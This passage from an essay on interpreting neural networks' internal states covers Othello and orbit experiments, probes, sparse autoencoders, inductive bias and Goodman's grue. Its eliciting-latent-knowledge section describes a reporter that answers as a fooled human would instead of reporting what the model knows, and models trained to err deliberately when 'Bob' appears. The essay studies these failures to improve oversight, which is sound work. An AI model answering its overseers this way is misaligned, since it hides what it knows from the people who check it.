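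The R-IB score (for respecting state) is high if sequences that end in the same state get the same label. The D-IB score (for distinguishing state) is high if sequences that end in different states tend to get different labels. A network that gives every sequence the same label does perfectly on R-IB and fails on D-IB. The scores depend only on which sequences share a state, so two networks whose states are reformulations of each other should get the same result. An ordinary probe's success can depend on how the state is described. In the board game Othello, for example, it depends on whether researchers describe the tiles as black and white or as the current player's and the opponent's.

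Vafa and colleagues tested five kinds of network on the line and on Othello. All five learned to predict legal moves, at least 99 per cent of the time in Othello and 100 per cent on the line, but their bias scores were much lower. In Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it, where 1 is perfect. An identical transformer not trained on Othello games scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning the game had made the transformer less likely to treat different boards differently.

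The networks seemed to be grouping states by their legal next moves. Many different Othello boards allow the same moves, as do the three middle positions on the line. The table therefore splits the score for distinguishing states by whether the states have the same legal next moves.

| Network | Line, same legal moves | Line, different legal moves | Othello, same legal moves | Othello, different legal moves |
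|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Mamba | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

Every network was worse at distinguishing states that allow the same moves than states that allow different moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to output the whole board, it often produced an incorrect board with the same legal moves as the true one.

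This looks like a partial coarsening. It can't be complete, because positions that allow the same moves can lead to positions that don't. On the line, positions 2 and 4 allow the same moves, but a step to the right from 4 leads to the end, where another step to the right is illegal. A network that represented 2 and 4 identically would soon predict illegal moves, unless it could recompute its position at every step. Transformers can do that because they attend to the whole sequence each time, while the other four networks carry a running state forward. This may be why the transformer has the lowest same-move score in both settings, though only narrowly in Othello.

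The networks' states also contained more information about the board than one would expect from the bias scores. When then trained to identify which player had more tiles, the transformer that had learned Othello was right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for one that hadn't. So the grouping describes how these networks extrapolate from a few examples, but they may still store distinctions that they tend not to use when extrapolating.

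### Orbits without a force law

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and rounded every coordinate to one of 7,000 values. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next positions with an R² above 0.9999. But planets move so little between observations that always repeating the last position would have scored about 0.998, judging by the errors they report. The network also did well at long range, with a squared error after 100 steps about a thousand times smaller than that of repeating the last position.

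The network did badly on the inductive bias probe. After brief training on simple functions of the planets' positions, velocities and masses, it made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. Vafa and colleagues then trained it to predict the force on a planet. When they gave it the true force at 1 per cent of the observations in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly.

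Vafa and colleagues repeated the test with about 10,000 simulated systems and searched automatically for a formula that fitted the predicted forces. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star and r is the distance between them. They ran the search on five samples of predictions and got five different formulas, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). For comparison, they used a simple model that received the true positions, velocities and masses, and predicted each force from the two most similar known cases. The search recovered Newton's law from this model's predictions all five times.

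Vafa and colleagues tested one network on five samples, which they call galaxies, drawn at random from the same test data. They write that the network behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample, but one function can't obey five laws on random samples of the same cases. More likely, the predictions followed no simple formula, and the search returned a different poor fit each time.

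### Were the masses in the data?

A more basic problem with asking this network for forces is that the force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, which its orbit doesn't reveal. The star pulls on a planet with force GMm/r², where M is the star's mass and m the planet's. Dividing by m gives the planet's acceleration, GM/r², which doesn't depend on m. A pebble and a Jupiter that start with the same position and velocity therefore follow the same orbit. The star's mass can be recovered from the coordinates, because in solar masses it equals a³/T², where a is half the orbit's longest diameter, in units of the Earth's distance from the Sun, and T is the period in years. The planet's mass would show only in its pull on the star or on other planets. Vafa and colleagues leave the pull between planets out of their simulation and treat the star's movement as negligible.

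In the main experiment, the coordinates contain essentially no information about the planets' masses, so no network could calculate the force from the coordinates. The comparison model succeeded partly because it received the masses directly. The five formulas are therefore much weaker evidence than they appear.

One of the paper's three partial answers is that, in the test with 10,000 systems, the training data included two true forces from each system the network would later face. One known force at a known distance determines GMm for that system, which gives the force at any other distance. But the network would have had to memorise a separate GMm for each of a thousand systems, so the test measures memory as much as physics.

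The test on our solar system is a better answer, because Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces so that the largest in each sequence had length 1. The force on a planet at twice its closest distance therefore has length ¼, whatever the planet's mass. So the coordinates contained everything the network needed, but it still did badly.

Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses that circle their common centre of mass. The heavier body stays closer to the centre, so the distances give the ratio of the masses, while the separation and the period give their sum. In principle, the orbits therefore determine both masses, though rounded coordinates would make the estimates imprecise for slow, distant pairs. The results were almost the same as before, and the search returned a force proportional to m₁/eʳ. The general conclusion therefore holds even if the missing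 masses undermine the most widely quoted table.

A small test with language models also avoided the problem. Vafa and colleagues gave three 2025 models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the coordinates of a planet at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, without saying it was a force. In their example, the force at (−26.06, −7.01) is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying this by the squared distance from the origin, about 728, gives 0.0212, and dividing 0.0212 by the squared distance at any other point gives the force there. At (−20.28, −15.66), it is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Newton's law surely appeared many times in the models' training data, yet most of their answers were poor.

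### Kepler or Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, criticise a different part of the experiment, the rounding of coordinates. The network treated each of the 7,000 possible values as a separate symbol and began training with a random list of numbers for each, so neighbouring positions were initially as unrelated as two random words. In the trained network that Vafa and colleagues released, the best linear readout of position from these lists had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. Liu and colleagues argue that a network without a good map of positions can't calculate distances, let alone forces. In smaller tests on sine waves, halving the number of symbols reduced the unexplained variance about 2.5-fold, while doubling the training data reduced it about 2.2-fold.

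The criticism has merit, but the 0.86 describes only the network's input layer. The predictions were far more accurate than that, so later layers must have recovered the positions in some other way. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the map might be nonlinear. They also report that changing the input wasn't enough to produce Newton's law.

They simulated single planets around a fixed star and gave their transformers exact coordinates, with random noise added in training to stop errors from building up. They varied the context length, which is the number of past positions the network can use. Newton's law needs only two past positions to predict the next one. Suppose a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) in one time step of 0.2. Continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity shifts it inwards by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199),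 which is the correct position to three decimal places. Kepler's method uses many past positions to find the ellipse, and then follows it.

Liu and colleagues trained linear probes to read the force, or the size and direction of the ellipse, from the networks' internal states. The table gives the approximate R² for the best layer.

| Context length | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
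| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

With two positions the network was closer to Newton, and with a hundred it was closer to Kepler. (A caption in the appendix states the opposite, that longer contexts favour Newton. It contradicts the text beside it and the main results, so it is almost certainly a slip.)

This doesn't show that the short-context network would pass the test that Vafa and colleagues' network failed. That test measured how the network learned new tasks, although Liu and colleagues write as if it had looked for forces in the network's internal representations. A good probe score doesn't guarantee that a network would use the force in a new task. Liu and colleagues' simulation was also easier because the star's pull had the same strength in every orbit, so the network could learn that strength as a fixed value in its weights. The simulation didn't involve planetary masses either. In Vafa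 and colleagues' data, the heaviest stars had ten times the mass of the lightest, so a network would need at least three positions, rather than two, to tell how hard the star pulls.

For a lone planet and a star of known gravitational strength, the two methods are reformulations of each other, because the planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse and its place on it, and vice versa. The methods become local rivals once something else can push the planet. If a rocket engine fires briefly, Newton's method needs only two positions recorded after the burn to continue correctly. A network that fits one ellipse to a hundred past positions would mix two different orbits until the positions from before the burn dropped out of its context. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would cope better with unfamiliar cases, but they don't report testing this.

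### What each position gains

A realist can point out that textbook quantities turn up in networks that weren't given them. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, adding systems also eliminated terms that had worked on the earlier ones, much as new evidence eliminates theories. But the clearest successes came after people who knew the answer chose a helpful restriction, such as a constant weekly change or a context of two positions. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier network that recovered Newton's law of gravity after its designers built his laws of motion into it.

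The realist can fairly reply that human scientists also prefer simple laws, and that a short context is a very general restriction that isn't specific to gravity. The harder problem is that longer contexts gave lower prediction errors, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. An engineer who selected networks by accuracy would therefore have kept the Keplerian one.

That result suits instrumentalists, as does the orbit network's accuracy without any usable force law. The orbit network's accuracy also weakens the no-miracles argument's premise that success would be very unlikely without an approximately true theory, at least if the theory has to include forces. But instrumentalists can't ignore internal states altogether, because a network's internal organisation affects how useful a tool it is. Othello networks with better bias scores also did better on new questions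 about the board, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97 depending on the question and the measure.

Structuralism handles the reformulations best. SciNet's combined angles, the scrambled variables from the videos and the spring's 42 weights all look right if what matters is the number of independent variables and how each state leads to the next, though they look wrong if we expect a network to contain the textbook's own symbols. Structuralists disagree about whether the Kepler and Newton networks share a structure. Someone who compares only the orbits that lone planets actually follow has to say they do. Someone who agrees with Ladyman that structure includes what *would* happen has to check what each network predicts after the rocket fires.

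## Whether a network's internal states have one correct reading

Liu and colleagues relied on probes trained on the internal states of their orbit networks to call one network Newtonian and another Keplerian. Such a claim describes a network much as the network's states may describe planets. It can therefore have reformulations, local rivals and coarsenings too, even though researchers can see every number the network computes.

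### Reading a variable and changing it

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation vector by a weight and adds the results. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples and test the probe on others. A non-linear probe is a small network that can recover variables a linear probe misses, but it may also do some of the computation itself.

A network may not use a variable that a probe can read, so researchers also change the network's internal state and observe the output. Li and colleagues' examples include a network that learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. A single unit tracked whether the review was positive. The network wrote negative text when researchers fixed that unit at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one.

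Li and colleagues require more than a simple function that recovers the world model from the internal states, because some trivial cases pass that test. A world model is learned only if no equally simple function recovers it from the input. Suppose a pendulum network receives the last two readings of the angle. Their difference divided by the time step is roughly the velocity, so a linear probe could read velocity directly off the input, and finding it in a middle layer would show very little. A world model is emergent if no simple function recovers it from the output either. This excludes sentiment in a network trained to report whether a review is positive, because the network would have to represent sentiment to do that task.

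A causal world model also predicts how some aspect of the output changes when researchers change the state. It is causally complete if it determines the whole output. The review unit doesn't do this, because it leaves the next letter undetermined. A model is local if it works only for some inputs. Li and colleagues suspect that local models are the most we can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

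These conditions depend on which functions count as simple, which researchers have to decide in advance. That decision changed the findings of the best-known experiment on board games.

### Mine or yours

Othello players place black and white discs on a board. A legal move traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a network similar to a language model that learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without ever receiving the board position. Non-linear probes recovered the position accurately from the network's internal states, but linear probes did poorly. Interventions on those states suggested that the position they represented could control the network's moves, at least in certain situations.

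The linear probes had been trained to classify squares as black, white or empty. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that the network stores the board linearly after all, but as "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player whose turn it is.

A little algebra explains the failure. For an occupied square, let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The colour c, which is 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

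c = m × t.

Suppose a linear probe calculates am + bt + k and answers "black" if the total is positive. It has to get four cases right:

| Disc belongs to | Player to move | Colour | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move | Black | Black | a + b + k > 0 |
| Opponent | White | Black | −a − b + k > 0 |
| Player to move | White | White | a − b + k < 0 |
| Opponent | Black | White | −a + b + k < 0 |

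Adding the requirements for black discs gives k > 0, while adding those for white discs gives k < 0. No weights satisfy both, so the probe can get at most three of the four cases right. A non-linear probe succeeds because it can multiply m by t.

The relation also works in reverse, since m = c × t. Given whose turn it is, the two boards contain the same information, so they are reformulations of each other. If the network had stored colour linearly, a linear probe for "mine" would have failed in the same way.

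Linearity does give "mine or yours" a special status *for this network*, whose later layers can easily read weighted sums. The rules are also simpler in these terms, because a legal move always traps "yours" between "mine", whereas a rule in terms of colour needs one version for Black and another for White. Researchers could control the network's moves by simple vector arithmetic on these directions. These facts are good evidence about the form in which the network uses the board, but they don't make "mine or yours" the correct description of an Othello board, since a spectator keeping score would find colours more useful.

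More recent work strengthens the case that such networks represent the board at all. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models and report up to 99 per cent accuracy in "unsupervised grounding", which matches internal states to the board without labelled pairs. The models also had very similar board features, but they had all learned the same game, so this similarity does not show that another kind of player would represent the board the same way. Li and colleagues add that the original network also relies on brittle rules of thumb, so its representation of the board explains only part of its behaviour.

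A badly chosen test could make a reformulation look like the network's own code. If researchers trained their probe only on positions where Black was about to move, "mine" and "black" would always coincide. The probe would score perfectly as a detector of black discs, but it would get every occupied square wrong when White was about to move. Results from the Black-to-move positions alone can't show whether the network stores what is "mine" or what is "black", though either version of the board can be recovered from the other once t is known.

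### Forty-five thousand explanations of one gate

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer the algorithm a network runs. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one algorithm meets the field's usual standards. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every possible explanation.

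There are several ways to compute XOR. One method checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then outputs 1 if either is true. These methods compute different intermediate values, so it seems reasonable to ask which one the network uses.

Méloux and colleagues looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed, and found 85. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to label every unit as a logic gate, consistently with its activations. They found an average of 536 labellings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

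A unit can have two labels. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The unit computes OR if we count anything above 0.25 as "on", and AND if we count only values above 0.75. Both labels are coarser descriptions of what the unit tracks, which is how many inputs are 1. Méloux and colleagues describe most of their explanations as incompatible, but some may conflict only if each is taken as a complete description of a unit. The 85 circuits need not conflict either, because removing the rest of the network shows that a circuit would be enough on its own but doesn't show that the intact network relies on it.

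The other method Méloux and colleagues tested is harder to dismiss because it uses interventions. It starts from a candidate algorithm and looks for units that correspond to the algorithm's variables. The match is perfect if changing the units always has the same effect as changing the variables. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

A network that computes one gate has only four basic inputs, so there are few ways to refute an explanation of it. When the networks learned several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though not noticeably further after four gates. But larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit method and from 8 to 3,700 for the intervention method. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the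 last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits. Language models have both far more tasks and far more units, so these results don't show which effect would be larger in them.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

Networks often encode a variable along a direction that spans many units, so researchers usually transform a network's state before testing for these variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that this transformation can make the test uninformative.

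In one of their tasks, each sentence describes two people, say Juana and Kristi, finding a mango, and ends with "Kristi gave it to". The right continuation is "Juana". A simple algorithm for this task has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and it outputs the other name. Here the variable is "second". If we replace it with "first", taken from another sentence, the algorithm outputs "Kristi". Researchers make the corresponding swap in the network by copying the relevant part of its state from the other sentence, then check whether it also outputs "Kristi". The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps that give the predicted answer.

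An alignment map is an invertible function that converts the network's state into new coordinates, some of which stand for the algorithm's variable. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any such function, every algorithm that solves a task matches every network that solves it. They assume that there are countably many inputs, that each layer keeps different inputs distinct and can still lead to every output, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.

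The proof relies on each state uniquely identifying its input under these assumptions. A complicated enough map can, in effect, recover the input from the state, compute the value of the algorithm's variable, and select a state that leads to the required output after the swap. Newman's objection therefore still applies when the test includes interventions, with an arbitrary map in place of an arbitrary pairing.

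Maps that researchers can train have the same problem. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models of four sizes, and only the two largest learned the mango task. With a non-linear map, the algorithm perfectly matched even untrained models of every size. For the largest model, a strong non-linear map gave near-perfect accuracy throughout training, although the model began to solve the task only around step 3,000. A linear map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own and was nearly perfect only at the end of training.

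Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that researchers should allow only linear maps, but say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task. Other researchers have found evidence that networks store some variables non-linearly, and a linear map could miss these.

A different restriction, based on one of their appendices, is to require that a map also work on new cases. When they fitted a map using some names and tested it on sentences with other names, its accuracy was low. The map had learned to manipulate the familiar cases without capturing a general rule. This test requires no assumption about how networks store information, so it is probably a better safeguard than linearity alone, but someone must know the right answers for the new cases.

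### Is there a correct list of features?

If researchers knew the basic units in which a network stores information, they could explain the network using only those units. Many hoped to find them with sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder learns a set of directions, called its dictionary, and each direction ideally stands for one recognisable feature. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) define canonical units as a unique, complete list of features that can't be divided further.

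They trained eight dictionaries, with between 768 and 98,304 entries, on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. To compare two dictionaries, they inserted entries from the larger one into the smaller one. An entry that made the reconstructed vectors more accurate had added something new, and one that made them less accurate had repeated something already there. Entries without a close counterpart in the smaller dictionary tended to help. The smallest dictionary was incomplete, since 657 of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest had no close counterpart in it. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". On text where it was active, the smallest dictionary's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the error of the dictionary containing the entry rose only from 2.23 to 2.52.

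A larger dictionary may have compounds as entries, though, so it isn't necessarily better. Suppose a network sees shapes in three colours and three forms. A small dictionary could have six entries, such as "blue" and "square", and use two for each shape. A larger one could have nine, such as "blue square", and use only one for each shape. Training rewards using few entries at a time, so it favours the compounds.

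Leask and colleagues looked for compounds by training another sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 entries of one of the larger dictionaries. It split the entry for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, astronomy and "German", as well as words starting with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of an entry's parts picked the correct entry out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The parts accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance in the original directions, so the entries are not just sums of these parts. Someone also had to choose the second autoencoder's size, and there is no more reason to think its parts are indivisible.

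For familiar coloured shapes, the six-entry and nine-entry dictionaries are reformulations of each other. But if the training data contained no green triangles, the larger dictionary might have no entry for them, while the smaller one could still represent them by combining "green" and "triangle", which would make the two local rivals. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several sizes and keep whichever suits the task. They studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries, and they remain unsure whether canonical units exist.

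*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines whether sparse autoencoders beat random baselines, which is a sensible question because Sutter and colleagues' maps did well on untrained networks. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) proposes "atomic" interpretable units as a standard for detecting entries that mix several meanings or duplicate one another.

### A no-miracles argument for features

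Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are more optimistic. They first apply the no-miracles argument to a successful network, to suggest that its states correspond to real things and that it contains an "ur-explanation", an ideal account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. They then apply the argument to researchers' explanations of the network. If an explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and the states it mentions pass Harding's tests for representation under intervention, they argue that it would be a miracle if the explanation didn't approximately match the ur-explanation. They conclude that we should be realists about features and that the ur-explanation is unique.

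The second application works only if wrong explanations rarely succeed. In the XOR network, 159 matches passed the intervention test perfectly. If exactly one of them were the true explanation, a random pick would have less than a 1 per cent chance of being right. Sutter and colleagues' result is worse for the argument, because their explanation succeeded on untrained networks, which had learned no algorithm to explain.

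Ayonrinde and Jaburi can reply that they require an explanation to predict activations closely, whereas the gate labels predicted only whether a unit was above or below a threshold. A unit labelled OR, for example, could have an activation of 0.5 or 1. They cite an account of how a small network does modular arithmetic as meeting their stricter standard, and concede that some other explanations fit the layers less well.

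A stricter standard still allows more than one reading. Every network has a complete record of its calculations, which predicts every activation exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the "straightforward explanation" and reject it because it is neither concise nor illuminating. If an explanation must also be concise, someone has to decide what it may leave out, and different choices can produce different explanations that succeed equally well.

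A weaker version of the argument still holds if researchers fix a simple class of maps in advance. Success is then surprising, since linear maps matched the mango algorithm well only once the model had learned the task. It is also good evidence that the network contains the variable and uses it. In Othello, this supports the claim that the network represents who owns each disc. It doesn't show that the only correct description of the board is "mine or yours" plus whose turn it is, rather than colour plus whose turn it is.

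### Eliciting latent knowledge

So far, the competing readings have mostly been harmless or easy to test. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a more dangerous case in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One network, the predictor, receives a plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond in place. The predictor may have an internal state that distinguishes these plans from safe ones, but its predicted video shows the diamond in place either way.

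One remedy is to train another network, the reporter, to read the predictor's states and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People supply the training answers, so the training cases must be ones where they can tell what happened. Two different reporters would fit those cases perfectly: a direct translator, which answers according to what the predictor's states imply about the diamond, and a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the video would say and gives that answer.

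| Case | Diamond in vault? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: theft in full view | No | No | No |
| Later: theft with a tampered camera | No | No | Yes |

These reporters are local rivals. The readings "mine" and "black" were easy to separate because anyone could label a position with White to move. But people mislabel the case that would separate these reporters, so adding it to the training data would favour the human simulator.

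Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered many ways to make training produce the direct translator, and looked for a conceivable case in which each would fail. For example, penalising complicated reporters fails if the predictor's concepts are so unlike ours that translating them is more complicated than simulating a person, and penalising slow reporters fails if translation takes longer than simulation.

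The problem also assumes that the predictor distinguishes the two situations internally. If the predictor uses the same internal state for a safe diamond and a convincing fake video, because both lead to the same pixels, no reporter can recover the difference from that state.

Burns and colleagues tried to avoid human answers altogether in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They gave a language model each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and trained a probe to assign each version a probability of being true. If p is the probability for "yes" and q the probability for "no", the training loss is

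(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)².

The loss is zero when one probability is 1 and the other is 0, so it rewards the probe for being consistent and confident. Across six models and ten datasets, the probe was about 4 per cent more accurate on average than the models' own answers.

Farquhar and colleagues showed in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that any yes-or-no property of the questions can bring this loss to zero. A probe for what a particular person believes is as consistent and confident as a probe for the truth. When they inserted the opinion of a character called Alice into the text, the probes often tracked her opinion instead of the correct answer, as a human simulator would.

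Mallen and colleagues had better results with human labels in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). They trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and checked whether linear probes could still recover the right answers. Measured by how well it ranked true statements above false ones, the best method recovered 89 per cent of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75 per cent on questions harder than those used to train the probe.

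This is encouraging because it shows that a simple probe can recover correct answers from a model's internal states when its output is wrong. But the researchers had designed extra training to produce these errors, and they could confirm that the probes worked on hard questions only because they already knew the answers.

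## When a model can be trusted outside its training data

Mallen and colleagues could confirm that their probes worked on hard questions only because they already had the answers. People who rely on a model under new conditions usually have no answers yet. It is tempting to argue that they should never rely on one:

1. Other descriptions would have fitted the training data as well as the model's own.
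2. So the data do not show that the model's description is the correct one.
3. A model deserves trust on new cases only if we have evidence that its description is the correct one.
4. So the model does not deserve trust on new cases.

The first premise is true of almost every network, so if the argument worked, it would rule out relying on any of them. The third premise is wrong, because alternatives to a model's description matter only if they lead to a different answer to the question the model's user will ask.

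### Which alternatives do harm

Take the first weeks of an epidemic. In the standard textbook model, S is the share of people who can still catch the disease, I is the share who are infectious, and

I′ = βSI − γI,  S′ = −βSI.

Here β measures how fast infectious people pass the disease on, and γ measures how fast they recover. Some forecasters instead use the average length of an infection, 1/γ, and the number of people each early case infects, β/γ. The two pairs are reformulations of each other and give the same forecast for every population, so it doesn't matter which pair a network has stored. The LeJEPA planning theorem gave the same result for rotated coordinates.

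Early in an epidemic, the susceptible fraction S is close to 1, so infections grow at the rate β − γ, the transmission rate minus the recovery rate. We can therefore estimate β − γ from early case counts, but not β or γ separately.

| | Disease A | Disease B |
|---|---|---|
| β, per day | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| γ, per day | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Early growth rate, per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Largest share infectious at one time | 15% | 2% |
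| Share infected by the end | 80% | 37% |

The two accounts are local rivals. Both predict that cases will double in the next week, so a hospital can ignore the choice between them if it needs only that forecast, but not if it is deciding how many beds to buy.

A coarsening causes a different problem. Suppose a network tracks only the total number of infectious people, and so treats an outbreak among children and one among pensioners as the same state. It may forecast the total well while the two groups mix as usual. If the schools close, the two outbreaks develop differently, but the network cannot distinguish them.

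So the third premise should require only that the descriptions not yet ruled out give about the same answer to the question being asked. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, sets nearly this standard for scientific uses of machine learning, calling an answer identified when every mechanism that fits the evidence and the stated assumptions gives that same answer. By that test, early case counts identify next week's cases but not the final toll.

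McCormick also proves that if two mechanisms produce the same data but give different answers, no method that uses only the data can keep its chance of error below one half under both. Because the data are the same, the method has the same probability of giving any particular answer under both mechanisms, so its two chances of error add up to at least one. Collecting more data of the same kind cannot help. McCormick's other two propositions concern only reformulations of the hidden variables, so on their own they give no reason to doubt a forecast.

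### A correct description is not enough

The opposite mistake is to think that a model with the correct description must be safe to use anywhere. Ecologists have a simple formula for an insect population that breeds once a year:

next year's x = r × x × (1 − x),

where x is the population on a scale from 0 to 1 and r measures how fast the insects breed. If r is 2.5, the population settles at 0.6, and near that level any error in counting it shrinks by half each year. If r is 4, an error doubles each year on average. A network that had learned the formula perfectly, and received counts accurate to one part in a thousand, could forecast the first population indefinitely. Its forecasts of the second would be worthless after about ten years.

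The network also needs the right value of r. If r was always 2.5 in training, the network may have stored it as a fixed number, and it would then keep predicting 0.6 after a warmer climate had changed the breeding rate. The forecast can also fail if a predator arrives that the formula leaves out, whether we call the formula false or just incomplete.

A model doesn't have to be exactly right to be trusted. Engineers design bridges with Newton's mechanics, even though relativity and quantum theory have replaced it, because the error is far too small to matter for a bridge.

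### Green and grue

No amount of data can by itself determine how to extend a pattern to new cases. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known example in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date, say 1 January 2030, and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the data equally well, but the first implies that emeralds first examined in 2031 will be green, while the second implies that they will be blue.

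Goodman argued that a date in its definition doesn't make "grue" an artificial word, because which definitions mention a date depends on the words we start with. Suppose "bleen" covers blue things examined before 2030 and green things not examined by then. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a date to define "green", as "grue if examined before 2030, and otherwise bleen".

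In the grue example, the difference in vocabulary is harmless, but a difference in prediction would not be. A speaker of the grue language can say that emeralds are grue if examined before 2030 and otherwise bleen, which is a reformulation of our own belief that emeralds are green. The speaker disagrees with us only if they extend the pattern by expecting every future emerald to be grue, which is a local rival of what we expect. So a strange vocabulary inside a network isn't a reason to distrust it, but we need to know which patterns the network extends.

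Goodman's own solution was that when predicting new cases, we should use words that have a record of use in past predictions, such as "green" rather than "grue". This describes what people do better than it justifies it. Another solution is to use Lewis's natural properties, but we would still need a way to tell which properties are natural.

Similar rules occur outside philosophy. Suppose a hospital will soon replace its scanner. Its old scans support the rule "bright patches are tumours" and the rule "bright patches are tumours on the old scanner, and dark ones on the new" equally well. The architecture and training of a network trained on those scans give it an inductive bias, which determines which rule it follows.

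### What no free lunch does and does not imply

The no-free-lunch theorems are a mathematical version of Goodman's point. Suppose a doctor records ten yes-or-no facts about each patient. There are 1,024 possible kinds of patient, and a learner knows the correct diagnosis for 1,000 of them. The diagnosis for each of the other 24 could be positive or negative, so 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, rules fit everything the learner knows. For any one of the 24 kinds, half of those rules give a positive diagnosis and half a negative one, so any prediction is right under half of the rules. David Wolpert published a general version of this result in 1996.

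That average counts every rule as equally likely. Sterkenburg objects in *Values in Machine Learning* that this begs the question, because giving all the rules equal weight assumes that the diagnoses are random, and nobody can learn a random pattern. Sterkenburg prefers a version without the averaging: for any learner there is some possible world in which it will very probably do badly. This implies that every learner needs assumptions that suit some situations and not others, but not that all assumptions are equally good.

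Sterkenburg is arguing against philosophers who infer that social or political values must fill the gap the data leave. Often a belief about the subject fills it. A chemist who thinks that each crystalline substance has a single characteristic form can examine one sample of a salt and draw a conclusion about all of them. The belief might be wrong, but she holds it because she thinks it is true. (Sterkenburg agrees that convenience and other values enter in practice, for instance when engineers choose assumptions that make the computation manageable.)

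Learning theory can also justify the general method that a learner applies to its assumptions. Suppose the learner considers K possible rules and picks the one with the fewest mistakes on m examples. With a probability of at least 95 per cent, its error rate on further cases exceeds that of the best of the K rules by no more than

2√(ln(40K) / 2m).

With 1,000 rules and 10,000 examples, the formula gives a bound of less than 0.05, or 5 percentage points. If the learner instead allows every possible rule for patients with 20 recorded facts, the bound is about 12, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1. The learner therefore has to restrict the rules it considers to get a guarantee. Sterkenburg points out that this reason for preferring simple models doesn't depend on the world being simple.

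The guarantee doesn't ensure that the best of the K rules is a good one, and it covers further cases only if they come from the same distribution as the examples. Sterkenburg discusses an early network by Yann LeCun and colleagues that read handwritten digits, trained on postcodes from letters passing through the post office in Buffalo, New York. LeCun and colleagues reported that it failed on writing styles missing from the training set. A learner's method can be fully justified and still carry no guarantee for handwriting from another city. Whether its inductive bias suits that handwriting is an empirical question, which can be answered by collecting letters there.

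### Equally accurate in training, different afterwards

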